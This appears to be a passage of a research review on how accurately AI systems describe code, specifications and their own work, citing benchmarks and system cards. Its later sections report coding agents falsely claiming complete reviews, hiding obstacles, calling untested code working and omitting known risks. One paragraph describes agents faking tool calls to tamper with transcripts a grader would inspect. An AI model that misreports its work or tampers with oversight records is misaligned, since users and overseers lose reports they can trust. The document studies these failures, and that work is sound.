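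Three authors labelled the parts of each summary. Of these parts, 47.9% lacked information that was in the report and 12.3% contained something fabricated. Omissions make up four fifths of the combined 60% "error rate", and some were unavoidable because the researchers capped the summaries at 180 or 90 tokens. The fabrications are more worrying because the model was explicitly allowed to leave a heading empty.

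Agreement was much higher here, with a kappa of 0.85, probably because the annotators compared one text with another and did not have to work out what a program does. Their "supported" label does not guarantee truth, however, because a faithful summary will repeat any misunderstanding by the person who reported the fault.

### Measurements on newer models

The models in all these experiments are old by the standards of late 2026. The best evidence on a more recent model comes from a real project. *Between the Commits* (Leith, 2026) examined Claude Sonnet's responses to its user while the Anthropic model built a 21,000-line program over several weeks. Leith used one model to split 678 responses into single statements. Two models from competing companies then checked a sample of about 3,900 statements against the code and the project's records. The sample came from the prominent parts of the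 responses, such as conclusions and summary tables.

About 94% of simple factual statements were accurate. The two scorers put accuracy at 91.1% and 89.5% for explanations of how existing code works, which are closest to the comments in the earlier experiments. A person checked 400 of the scorers' verdicts and agreed with about 98% of those on facts and explanations.

These percentages are per statement, whereas Kang's are per comment, so they don't show that the error rate has fallen from a fifth to a tenth. Excluding proposed fixes, between 21.6% and 23.0% of responses contained at least one error. A low error rate per statement can produce this result, since a response with four independent statements, each with a 6% chance of being wrong, has a 22% chance of containing an error.

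Some of the errors contradicted what Claude had just found. It counted fewer than 300,000 calls to each of four low-level functions, then told the user 33 seconds later that they were "called millions of times during any parsing", a claim that missing context cannot explain.

Leith studied one program and one user, and the questions were those that came up during the work. To find out how much models have improved, someone would need to give Kang's 180 methods to a current model and label its comments by the same rule.

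Other recent studies use models as judges, with little or no human checking. *Remember Your Trace* (2026) splits the documentation of whole projects into single claims and has a small Claude model label each one as consistent with the code, inconsistent or irrelevant. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) uses a jury of language models to test generated model cards, which are documents that describe a trained AI model. The jury rated more than half of the cards entirely correct, but it was given only the files that each card cited, so it could have missed contradictions with other files.

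### Why similarity scores do not measure truth

Checking claims by hand is slow. Katzy and colleagues spent 500 hours on their error categories and labels. For years, researchers studying comment generation mostly relied on automatic scores that compare generated text with human-written text. The best known, BLEU, comes from machine translation. It measures what share of the words and short word sequences in the generated text also occur in the human text, with a penalty if the generated text is too short.

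In this constructed example, the human comment is "Returns null if the key is unknown".

| Generated comment | True? | Words shared | Word pairs shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns null if the key is known | No | 6 of 7 | 5 of 6 |
| Gives null for a missing key | Yes | 2 of 6 | 0 of 5 |

The false comment scores far higher. Truth can depend on a single word, and BLEU gives that word no more weight than any other. Newer scores convert each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compare the lists. This can match a sentence with its paraphrase, but two sentences about the same key and the same null value may still score as similar when one contradicts the other. Katzy and colleagues found that such scores often failed to distinguish correct comments even from random tokens.

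The human text is also an imperfect standard, because a generated comment that adds a true and useful detail loses points for differing from it. In the study by Guelman and colleagues, the comments that people rated better than the original had the lowest median BLEU score, 18.9, compared with 25.9 for the entirely incorrect ones. Across all ratings, the correlation with BLEU was −0.28. ROUGE-L, another overlap score, had a correlation of 0.49. However, the raters were judging closeness to the original, so some correlation with a score that measures closeness is expected.

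BLEU scores have almost no correlation with human judgments of accuracy. In Kang's data, BLEU and eight other automatic checks had no statistically significant relationship with accuracy, although the sample of 141 clearly labelled comments may have been too small to detect a weak one. *ReFEree* (Bae, Na and colleagues, 2026) reports correlations between BLEU and human ratings of factual consistency of about 0.02 for Python and 0.07 for Java.

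The results of Liu and colleagues are the most favourable to BLEU. A randomly chosen sound commit message scores higher than a randomly chosen hallucinated one about 65% of the time, against 50% by chance. Part of this advantage comes from the labelling, because the annotators accepted any message that meant the same as the human one. For review comments, the figure was about 55%.

Developers can still use BLEU to check whether a model has learned the usual style and length of comments, but the score doesn't measure whether a comment is true.

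### Short snippets, selected code and unknown intentions

Most of these experiments showed the model only a single method, class or change, which probably caused some of the errors. GPT-3.5 could not look up the class whose fields it got wrong, whereas a coding agent could open the file. But an agent that writes a README has to make claims about dozens of files at once, and tests on single methods are weak evidence of how well it does that.

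The choice of code also affects the results. Kang and colleagues picked the methods with the longest human comments, from files in which developers had fixed faults, because detailed comments make checking easier and such methods are likely to be important. But a method that needs a long comment is probably harder to describe correctly than one that returns a stored value, so GPT-4's rate of one in five may be too high for ordinary code. Guelman and colleagues found a weak tendency in the opposite direction, with slightly better ratings for longer and more complex code, and suggest that longer code gives the model more information.

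Annotators also cannot know what the author intended, so they rely on the original comment. If that comment is out of date, they may mark a true description as false. The code often does not settle the matter either. Kang and colleagues could reach a clear verdict on only 141 of GPT-3.5's 180 comments, because some methods required specialist knowledge. Commit messages are even harder to judge, since the changed lines may not show the reason for the change.

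Finally, the models in the controlled experiments were describing other people's code, so they had no plan of their own to confuse with the result and no unfinished work to report. A model is also less likely to invent a feature, such as online multiplayer, when commenting on one existing method than when describing a whole product, especially one it has just built.

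## Experiments on requirements and formal specifications written by models

In most of the experiments on comments, people judged whether the text was true, and they often disagreed, partly because English is vague. Models now also write formal specifications, which use logic, so a computer can often decide whether a given output meets them. Like prose requirements, formal specifications first state what a program must do and later serve as descriptions of the finished program, but their faults have exact definitions.

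### Preconditions, postconditions and invariants

Consider a function f that receives a list of whole numbers, a, and returns a sorted list, b. Its precondition says which inputs it has to handle, here any finite list of whole numbers. Its postcondition says how the output must relate to the input. For sorting, this takes two requirements:

order: bᵢ ≤ bⱼ whenever i < j

same contents: every number occurs as often in b as in a

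An invariant is a statement that stays true while a program repeats a step. For example, one sorting method takes the numbers one at a time and inserts each into its place among those before it. Its invariant is that after k numbers, the first k are in order and the list still has the same contents as the original list a. Once k reaches the length of the list, the invariant implies the postcondition. A verifier, a program that checks proofs about code, often needs an invariant to reason about a loop.

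### Weak, false and contradictory specifications

P(a) is the precondition, Q(a, b) is the postcondition as written, and R(a, b) is what the client wanted. The symbols ∃, ∀, ∧ and ¬ mean "there is", "for every", "and" and "not".

| Defect | Formula |
|---|---|
| Too weak: it permits a wrong output | ∃a ∃b: P(a) ∧ Q(a, b) ∧ ¬R(a, b) |
| False of the program f | ∃a: P(a) ∧ ¬Q(a, f(a)) |
| Contradictory: some valid input has no permitted output | ∃a: P(a) ∧ ∀b ¬Q(a, b) |

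A postcondition that requires only that the output be in order is too weak for a sorting function. A function that ignores its input and returns an empty list would satisfy it, because an empty list has no numbers to be out of order.

Suppose a model writes the postcondition that every number in the output must be larger than the one before it. A correct sorting function turns [2, 2] into [2, 2], so the postcondition is false of that function. It would be true of a function that sorts the list and drops duplicates.

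If the specification also requires the output to have the same contents as the input, it becomes contradictory. For the input [2, 2], one requirement forces the program to drop a 2 and the other forbids it, so any program that returns a result will break at least one of them. Lists without repeated numbers don't trigger the conflict, so a developer could use the program for a long time before noticing it.

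A contradictory precondition has the opposite effect. No input can satisfy it, so the verifier has nothing to check and accepts every program. Automatic solvers can search for both kinds of contradiction, but the search may not finish on a complicated specification.

Preconditions can also be too strong without being contradictory. *Spec-Harness* (2026) gives a model-written example for a function that swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. The precondition excluded valid inputs such as "+". The postcondition was too weak, because it required only that a lowercase letter become some capital letter, which would allow "a" to become "Q". The verifier reported no errors because the program satisfied the specification.

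### Scoring with right and wrong outputs

Researchers usually score a generated specification by testing whether it accepts correct outputs and rejects wrong ones. They get the wrong outputs by altering correct ones or by running mutants, which are copies of a correct program with a deliberate fault, such as a plus sign changed to a minus. A contradictory postcondition would count as too strong in these tests, because it rejects correct outputs.

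*Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of this kind. It had models turn English comments into postconditions that a computer could check, and proposed separate measures for whether a postcondition is correct and whether it is complete. Some of the generated postconditions were precise enough to expose 64 past faults in large Java projects.

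*VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) contains 189 small tasks in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. One task is to remove the item at position 2 of a list, counting from 0. Given [1, 2, 3, 4, 5], the specification must accept [1, 2, 4, 5] and reject [1, 2, 4], [2, 2, 4, 5] and [1, 2, 4, 4]. OpenAI's o3, the best general-purpose model tested, wrote correct code for 72.6% of the tasks and a correct specification for 52.3%, and completed a proof for 4.9%.

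The result depends heavily on which wrong outputs are chosen. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) points out that rejecting a mutant shows only that the specification excludes at least one wrong output from that mutant. In *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026), the five models' completeness scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.26. Claude 4.5's score rose from 0.21 to 0.29 when the researchers left out the mutants written by language models. Mutants can also make a score too low. Two of the 33 mutants of the case-swapping function behave exactly like the original, so no correct specification could reject them.

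### Newer benchmarks

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) used a tougher set of tests. Its 581 problems come from the programming contest site Codeforces, where competitors submit inputs to try to break each other's solutions. The researchers ran each generated specification on these inputs as well as on the official tests. The table shows the share of problems for which the specification passed.

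| Model | Only tests it should accept | All tests |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% |

For GPT-5.3 Codex, the 19-point gap consists of specifications that accepted everything they should have but also something they should have rejected. Of 187 problems for which the model had written a wrong specification, it solved 153 in Python, so it often understood the problem well enough to program it. Not every failure was a misstatement of the task, because some specifications did not compile and each attempt had a budget of $2.50. When the model judged its own specifications, it approved 49 of 191 that the tests had shown to be wrong.

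A different way of testing can produce much lower scores. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models on 164 short tasks in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, including one that sorts only every third item of a list. A model's specification passed only if there was a formal proof that it accepted each correct output and no proof that it accepted a wrong one. Scores ranged from 1.22% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 28.05% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

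These figures are weak evidence of how often models misstate a task. Gemini wrote the proofs, and even with specifications that experts had written and reviewed, it succeeded on all the correct outputs for only 30.49% of tasks. A score of 28% is therefore close to the highest a good specification writer could expect on this test. Many of the models' failures were syntax errors, which a programmer would notice at once.

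### Specifications for real software

Unlike contest problems, which state their rules in full, fault reports from users of real software are often just a few vague sentences. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) gave 500 real issues of this kind to Claude Opus 4.8 and measured how often the model's changes passed hidden tests. The figures for specifications are averages over three verification systems.

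| What the agent had | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| The issue and the code | 85.0% |
| The same, with instructions to write and verify its own specification | 84.8% |
| The location of the necessary change | 88.2% |
| A correct specification | 95.1% |

Writing its own specification did not help the agent, but receiving a correct one raised its score by ten points. About three points of that gain could come from the specification showing where to make the change. The rest may overstate what an ordinary developer could achieve by writing a good specification, because the system that wrote the correct ones had seen the reference fix and the hidden tests. The researchers did, however, reject any specification that revealed the fix.

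A panel of language models then audited specifications that Claude had written from the issue and the code alone. Between 46.0% and 61.4% passed, depending on the verification system. The main fault, found in 42.5% of cases on average, was covering only part of the behaviour the issue required. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), which audited Claude's specifications in Lean, likewise found missing constraints more often than wrong ones. Model auditors' verdicts are weaker evidence than failed tests, but these auditors could run programs through the verifier to support their objections.

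Of the specifications that accompanied failed fixes, 92.3% did not pass the audit, but neither did 50.5% of those that accompanied successful fixes. An agent can evidently repair a program correctly and still write a specification that omits part of what it repaired.

Comparing such studies takes care because "sound" and "complete" have no settled meaning. In *Verus-SpecGym*, a sound specification permits no wrong behaviour and a complete one permits all correct behaviour. *SWE-Proof* swaps the two definitions.

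### Specifications that copy a fault

A model that sees both the requirement and the code can base its specification on either. The choice doesn't affect the result if the code is correct. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three models 903 human-written contest programs known to be wrong. They included the English requirement for each program but didn't tell the models that the code was faulty. A specification faithful to the requirement should make verification of these programs fail.

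For each model, only about a quarter of the programs received a specification that the researchers could classify as faithful. The true share may be much higher for GPT-5.5, because the automatic check could not classify 303 of its specifications, many of them complicated. The researchers had also turned off the models' reasoning.

The most harmful outcome, in which the verifier accepted a faulty program, was rarer. It happened with 33 of the faulty programs when GPT-5.5 wrote the specifications and with 83 when the smaller GPT-5.4 mini did. In 27 of GPT-5.5's 33 cases, the specification followed the faulty code, and in the other six it was too weak to expose the fault. A specification that follows faulty code accurately describes the program, so it is hard to recognise as a wrong statement of the requirement.

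Choosing specifications by whether they pass verification could make this worse, because specifications that mirror the code are easier to prove. In a separate test on correct programs, 22.7% of specifications passed when the models saw only the code, compared with 18.5% when they also saw the requirement.

### What a proof settles

When a verifier accepts a program, it has established that

∀a: if P(a), then Q(a, f(a))

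A proof that the program satisfies the postcondition Q covers every valid input, including those that no tester thought of. Unless there is an error in the verifier or its assumptions, Q is true of the program. But the client wanted R, which is not part of the proof. If Q is too weak, the program can satisfy Q on every valid input and still be wrong. Nobody can prove that Q matches R while R exists only as an English request or an idea in the client's head.

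The extreme case is a program with no postcondition. For *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier system that writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. On one set of short tasks, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. The verifier had checked other properties, such as that the programs would eventually stop. Vempaty and colleagues do not blame the system, whose instructions never asked for postconditions. It would be a mistake, however, to report "99.1% verified" as if it meant "99.1% correct".

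A postcondition can also be present without constraining the result. *Path2Spec* (2026) found one requiring that a result lie between the smallest and largest whole numbers the data type can hold, which is true of any value of that type. A check that a postcondition exists would not catch this. Vempaty and colleagues' own system requires each postcondition to refer to a separately written specification, yet 11.5% of its verified programs on one benchmark and 14.8% on another failed hidden tests.

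*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes a mistake of this kind in security software written by coding agents. One routine for FrodoKEM, a scheme for exchanging encryption keys, always encoded two bits per coefficient, which is correct only for the scheme's smallest setting. All the proofs succeeded, and the tests for the smallest setting passed. Only tests with published answers for the larger settings revealed the fault.

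Models can write stronger specifications when tests guide them. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) combined models with test oracles and reported no overly weak specifications among the 108 Dafny problems its system solved. This result depends on having tests with correct answers.

### Disagreement between programs

Often there is neither a trusted specification nor a set of correct answers. *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2026) estimates error without either. The researchers ask a model to write several programs from one description, run them all on the same inputs, and measure how often two of them give different outputs.

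Let p₁ and p₂ be two programs that the model writes independently from the same description, X a random input, and f* the correct program. The error E is the probability that a generated program gives the wrong output, and the disagreement I is the probability that two generated programs differ:

E = Pr[p₁(X) ≠ f\*(X)]

I = Pr[p₁(X) ≠ p₂(X)]

If both programs gave the correct output, they would give the same output. So whenever they differ, at least one is wrong. The probability that at least one of two things happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities, and each program is wrong with probability E. Therefore

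I ≤ E + E = 2E, and so E ≥ I/2

If two programs disagree on 30% of inputs, their average error rate is at least 15%. This bound can be close to the actual error rate. If one program in ten gets a yes-or-no question wrong, two programs disagree with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. The bound is then 0.09, and the actual error rate is 0.10.

The bound can also be useless if every program misreads the description in the same way. Suppose the description says "sort the names", and every program puts capital letters before lowercase ones, as many programming languages do by default. "Zoe" then comes before "adam". If the client wanted ordinary alphabetical order, all the programs are wrong, but the bound is zero because they agree.

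Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models on MBPP and HumanEval, two sets of short Python tasks, with ten programs per task and 1,000 inputs. The values in the third row of the table are half those in the second.

| Average over 16 models | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 30% | 11% |
| Disagreement | 12% | 6% |
| Lower bound on the error | 6% | 3% |
| Tasks with errors on which some programs disagreed | 69% | 66% |
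| Error on tasks where all programs agreed | 19% | 5% |

Disagreement between programs exposed about two thirds of the tasks with errors, which is a good result for a method that uses no correct answers. The bound is a poor estimate of the error, at about a fifth of the true figure on MBPP and a quarter on HumanEval. When the programs agreed, the expected error was lower but still substantial. Writing 50 programs instead of ten raised GPT-4o's detection rate on MBPP from 72% to 81%, and the cost from about $9 to $44.

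The method also assumes that each input has exactly one correct output, but many descriptions leave choices open. If a request says to sort employees by age, two programs may order people of the same age differently and both be right. Valentin and colleagues' guarantee of no false alarms does not cover such cases. The disagreement would still be useful, because it shows that the description does not fully specify the program's behaviour.

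### Tools that start from a specification

GitHub's Spec Kit and Amazon's Kiro apply a less formal version of the same idea. Both start with a specification in ordinary prose, followed by a plan or design and a list of tasks, before an agent writes any code. In *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found files of this kind in more than 73,000 public GitHub projects. Nearly all the files were first added in 2025 or later.

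Models write much of this text. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) examined student projects and found 27 prompts that asked an agent to write a specification. Their median length was 120 words, and the shortest was "you can write the spec". Specifications that agents had committed to the projects had a median length of 677 words. An agent that expands a short request into a long specification has to supply many of the requirements itself. If it never builds some of them, anyone who reads the specification as a description of the software will find phantom features in it.

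In the same projects, 12% of the specifications committed by agents had no commit that implemented them, compared with 69% of those committed without declaring an agent. In four projects, more than 90% of the lines of code could be traced to a specification, while in one project only 2% could, and in another none. These figures depend on labels in the commit messages, which some students rarely used. A label also shows only which specification a change was meant to serve, and the code may not do what that specification requires.

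Whether a specification stays accurate depends partly on what happens to it after the first version. *The Spec Growth Engine* (2026) classes Kiro as a tool whose specifications are deleted once the feature ships. It says that Spec Kit is meant to keep specifications in step with the code but in practice starts a new branch for each change. Deleting a specification removes a description that could be false, but also removes the record of what the client wanted. In the 21 interviews by Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, developers said they compared the specification with the code mainly when they completed a change. Many also put implementation details in their specifications, which may help the agent but go out of date sooner.

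There is little evidence that these tools improve software. In *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026), projects with better specifications tended to have fewer bugs per thousand lines, but the correlation was weak (−0.18), and careful teams may both write better specifications and produce fewer bugs. Taghavi and Bhavani (2026), in *Spec Kit Agents*, added steps that check each stage of the work against the existing code, because agents were inventing functions that the project did not have. Over 128 runs, a language model rated the results 0.15 points higher on a five-point scale when these steps were included.

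None of these studies reports how often finished code departs from its specification. To measure this, researchers would have to save the specification as it stood when the agent finished, split it into individual requirements, and test the program against each one.

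## Experiments on what coding agents report about their own work

Unlike a model describing someone else's function, a coding agent reporting on its own work usually has the information to be accurate, because the files it opened and the commands it ran are in its context. Researchers can therefore check the report against the transcript without guessing what the agent intended or judging the quality of the finished work. An agent overclaims when it reports work that its transcript shows it did not do.

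Smyth and colleagues summarise two studies that checked agents' reports under other conditions. Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, made tasks impossible with broken tools, missing files or decoy sources, and found that agents would hide the obstacle and report success. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, used existing benchmarks to look for "false success", where an agent claims to have finished a task but the final state of the environment contradicts the claim. Neither design shows how an agent reports on a long, tedious task that it could have finished but didn't.

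### OverclaimBench

OverclaimBench, built by Smyth and colleagues and released in September 2026, has five tasks of that sort. In each, the agent receives a folder of files in which the researchers have planted defects, and must write a one-page brief with an account of how it scoped its review.

| Task | Files to review | Planted defects |
|---|---|---|
| Audit the security of a billing service | 100 | 4 |
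| Review the settings of a cloud infrastructure | 100 | 1 |
| Decide whether a payments service is ready for release | 221 | 4 |
| Vet a collection of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 |
| Plan a software team's next round of work from its backlog | 519 | 3 |

The planted defects include a nightly backup that has been failing for weeks but still reports success, and a fraud alarm whose response someone has switched off.

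The study tested twelve models, eight in their makers' own command-line programs and four open models in Anthropic's Claude Code. Each model did each task 20 times, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three tasks involving code, for a total of 1,140 runs. The largest task would have filled only 76% of the smallest context window among the proprietary models.

A program counted a file as touched if the agent's tool results, whether from opening the file or from a search, included at least one line found in no other file. This rule is very lenient. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol touched all 240 proofs but read only 57% of the lines, and its statement that it had read all 240 did not count as an overclaim. In 17.8% of the runs that touched every file, the agent had read less than half of the lines.

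Even so, 774 runs (67.9%) left at least one file untouched. For each of these, the language model Claude Opus 4.8 read the agent's final message, any saved report and the list of untouched files, then classified what the agent had told the user. The agent admitted that its review was incomplete in 152 runs (19.6% of the 774), explicitly claimed a complete review in 409 (52.8%), and did neither in the other 213 (27.5%). Smyth and colleagues call the last two groups misleading. These groups make up 80.4% of the incomplete runs, or about 55% of all runs.

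### False claims and silence

The agents sometimes made false explicit claims about how much they had read. Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of the 240 proofs but reported that it had read all of them in full. Claude Opus 5 wrote that it had read all 221 files of the payments service, "not a sample", when it had opened 175. One of the 46 it skipped contained a defect that its review missed.

Omissions are harder to judge. GPT-5.6 Terra reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the same service. This was true, but compiling a file doesn't put its contents in the model's context, and 85 of the files never entered it. An agent may have good reasons to read selectively, and planning a team's work does not obviously require reading all 519 documents. But the agent had been asked how it scoped its review, so a user could reasonably expect it to mention the files it skipped.

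The models' reports differ more in how they mislead than in whether they do. These five models include those with the lowest and highest rates of misleading reports, at 59.0% of incomplete runs for Opus 5 and 96.2% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

| Model | Incomplete runs, of 100 | Claimed a complete review | Silent about the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 59.0% | 0.0% | 41.0% |
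| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 73.6% | 1.9% | 24.5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 9.8% | 65.9% | 24.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82 | 34.1% | 56.1% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78 | 56.4% | 39.7% | 3.8% |

Grok's users would have learned of the unread files less often than users of Opus 5, even though Grok would look by far the most honest of the models here on a test that counted only explicit falsehoods.

Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. This suggests that the false claims don't have the innocent explanation that agents round "nearly all" up to "all", since they would then be concentrated in runs that missed only a handful of files.

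### The defects that agents missed

The planted defects show how a false claim can harm the user. Each percentage below is a share of all the chances to report a defect.

| Coverage and report | Defects missed |
|---|---|
| Touched every file | 342 of 1,055 (32.4%) |
| Incomplete, silent about the gap | 273 of 650 (42.0%) |
| Incomplete, claimed a complete review | 720 of 1,237 (58.2%) |
| Incomplete, admitted the gap | 367 of 478 (76.8%) |

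Runs that overclaimed missed defects at 1.8 times the rate of runs that touched every file. Differences in what the agents read probably explain most of this gap. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when all the relevant lines had reached their context, and 1.8% of the time otherwise.

The honest runs did worst, so an agent's candour about its coverage is weak evidence that it was thorough. Candour still helps the user. In one run, Opus 5 reported reading 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and called the 113 unread proofs in one folder "the main gap in what I'm telling you". It had found two of the three defects, and its user knew where to look for more.

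The 76.8% also partly reflects the mix of tasks, since admissions were more common in the proof review, where defects are hard to spot. The comparison between 58.2% and 32.4% needs the same caution because it pools five tasks of unequal difficulty.

Reading a file did not guarantee an accurate account of it either. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single defective proof and asked for the usual sign-off. In the runs where it approved the proof, the model restated the faulty step in its correct form without mentioning the change. It also said that every step was justified, although the faulty step was the only one in the file with no justification. The model appears to describe the text it expects instead of the text it has, much as it does when function names are misleading.

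### Handing part of the work to other agents

Some coding agents can delegate parts of a job to subagents, which are other agents that report back to them. Requiring this delegation is a natural remedy for unread files. Smyth and colleagues tried it with three Claude and three GPT models in 1,200 additional runs. Half of the runs required subagents and half forbade them, with otherwise identical instructions.

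| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Files touched, on average | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews, of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading, as a share of incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading, as a share of all 600 reviews | 46.0% | 30.5% |

The last two rows support opposite conclusions. Smyth and colleagues stress the first of the two and conclude that delegation improves coverage but not honesty. The bottom row matters more to a user who has a report but can't tell whether the review was complete, and delegation improved that result considerably.

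The rise from 80.7% to 93.8% is also hard to interpret, because delegation changed which reviews stayed incomplete. Opus 5 had only six incomplete reviews left. The remaining reviews may be the ones in which any agent would have been less candid.

Delegating work to subagents could also cause false reports. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledges in its system card for Opus 5 that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. If a subagent falsely reports that it read a folder, the record that contradicts it may be in a transcript the main agent has never seen.

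### How far these rates apply

Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding on purpose, so 67.9% is not an estimate of the share of ordinary coding jobs that agents leave unfinished. They spread evidence across many files in nested folders, partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also refined the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models.

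The tests covered only five tasks, and the rates varied strongly between them. Running each task 20 times per model gives a good estimate for those five but little evidence about other tasks. The tested models also have successors, including GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, which appears in Google DeepMind's *Model cards*.

The judge model seems to be a smaller problem. Smyth and colleagues had it label each of the 774 incomplete runs eight times, and all eight labels agreed in 91.1% of cases. Most of the disagreements were about whether an agent had claimed a complete review or only failed to mention that it was incomplete, which doesn't affect the total number of misleading reports. The judge could still be consistently wrong, but this seems less likely because it already had the list of untouched files and only had to classify what the text claimed about them.

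The method also depends on a transcript that the agent cannot alter. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts from that incident showed clear evidence of faked tool calls. The agents expected a grader to inspect their transcripts and were testing ways to tamper with them.

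### Reports on newly built software

The agents in OverclaimBench reviewed existing files. In *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), coding agents built software, which is closer to writing a game and then its README. The software consisted of AI agents, such as one that translates scientific PDFs. The coding agent could test its work on a few visible cases and received scores and feedback. The researchers then ran the finished product on hidden cases.

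They compared the builders' final reports with the transcripts, the delivered files and the feedback. Their audit covered 61 reports, on products built from nothing or tuned toward a target score. Of these, 40 claimed completion and 21 admitted partial completion or failure. The record contradicted nine reports, all of which had claimed completion. If nine contradictions fell at random among 61 reports, the probability that all of them would land in the group of 40 is

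C(40, 9) / C(61, 9) ≈ 0.016

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, though the reports came from only five models and are not fully independent. Zero out of 21 does not mean that admissions are always accurate. With a true error rate of one in ten, a sample of 21 would still contain no errors about 11% of the time.

In four of the six contradicted reports on products built from scratch, the coding agent said its code worked but had never run the final version. GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its program produced the required output for both visible cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. Qwen3.6 called its web research agent complete and validated and said all citations resolved, but in the previous round's feedback, both visible cases had scored 5 out of 100, with no matching citations.

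A coding agent can also describe a different version of its program from the one the user receives. GPT-5.5 reported safer file writing and better input handling in a program it had been tuning. It had written those features into its fourth version, but the benchmark delivered the third, which had scored higher and didn't include them.

Nine of the 61 reports (15%) were false, a lower rate than in OverclaimBench, though the two studies used different criteria. Wang and colleagues did not count a report as contradicted just because the product failed on hidden cases. Eleven of the products built from scratch ended development with scores of at least 90 out of 100 on the visible cases, but they averaged 9.9 on the hidden ones. If a builder reports success on the visible cases for such a product, the report is true, but a customer who takes it to mean that the product works will be badly mistaken.

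The products also made false reports. In another set of tasks, builders added features to existing agents. In 13 of the 33 runs that delivered anything, the modified agent reported outcomes that its own logs or files contradicted. One reported that its run was complete, although it had left four of the five required kinds of output empty in every hidden case. A coding agent's mistake can thus reach people who never see its work report, through messages in the finished software.

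### What true reports leave out

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied omissions more broadly in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*. They examined how much of what an agent learned during a job could be recovered from its reports. The model HY4-preview worked on 37 real faults from SWE-bench in four stages: investigating the fault, writing a fix, testing it, and assessing the remaining risk. It reported to the user along the way.

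After each stage, a model extracted individual facts from the complete record and turned them into questions with reference answers. Fresh copies of a model then tried to answer the same questions from different material, and another model graded the answers. The main comparison used 4,799 questions.

| Material available to the reader | Score |
|---|---|
| The user's instructions and the agent's reports | 52.0% |
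| Everything shown in the terminal | 73.6% |
| The complete record, including the agent's reasoning | 92.7% |

The agent itself scored 93.6% when the researchers asked it the questions directly, so it could have supplied most of the missing facts to a supervisor who knew what to ask. In one job on Django, a framework for building websites, the agent had noticed that a password change could cause a server error on the user's other devices under certain configurations, but its progress reports didn't convey this.

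The gap remained even when the repair succeeded. In the 30 jobs where hidden tests confirmed the fix, readers of the reports scored 57.1% at the end and readers of the full record scored 91.9%, even though the agent had just been explicitly asked to assess the remaining risk.

The reports could score 52% without being half false, or even bad, because a report that answered every question about a job would be nearly as long as the transcript. How good they were depends on whether the missing facts were important. Two models independently judged whether a sample of questions was relevant to a supervisor's decisions, and on the 125 that both considered relevant, the gap was still 36.1 percentage points. However, no people made these judgements. The questions were also written by models and may favour details such as exact file names, though a gap of similar size remained on questions that two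 models classed as not depending on literal details.

Two people examined 195 of the facts that readers had failed to recover. They estimated, after weighting, that the report had mentioned the matter in too little detail in 55% to 59% of cases and had not mentioned it in 34% to 42%. One report, for example, referred to a test with a fake database program but didn't say which two scripts the agent had written or what each one did. Adding a bare mention of a missing fact made no measurable difference to readers' scores, but adding the evidence behind it raised them by about 19 points. Some of that gain was to be expected, because the researchers used the reference answers to choose the evidence.

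To test whether better writing would help, Xu and colleagues also had a model with access to the complete record rewrite the reports at about the same total length. On the 129 checkpoints in this test, scores rose from 67.2% to 75.5%. Telling the model which kinds of information readers usually missed brought no clear further gain. The increase of about eight points measures how much room the reports had for improvement, but it doesn't show that an agent would write the better version if a user asked for it.

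### Developers' own measurements

When AI companies release a new model, they usually publish a system card that describes how they tested it. Several cards now cover false reports of success. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims", and that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misbehaviours found in coding work.

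Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 also describes failures in everyday use. According to *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), the card draws on 886 internal sessions and reports that Mythos 5 skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts.

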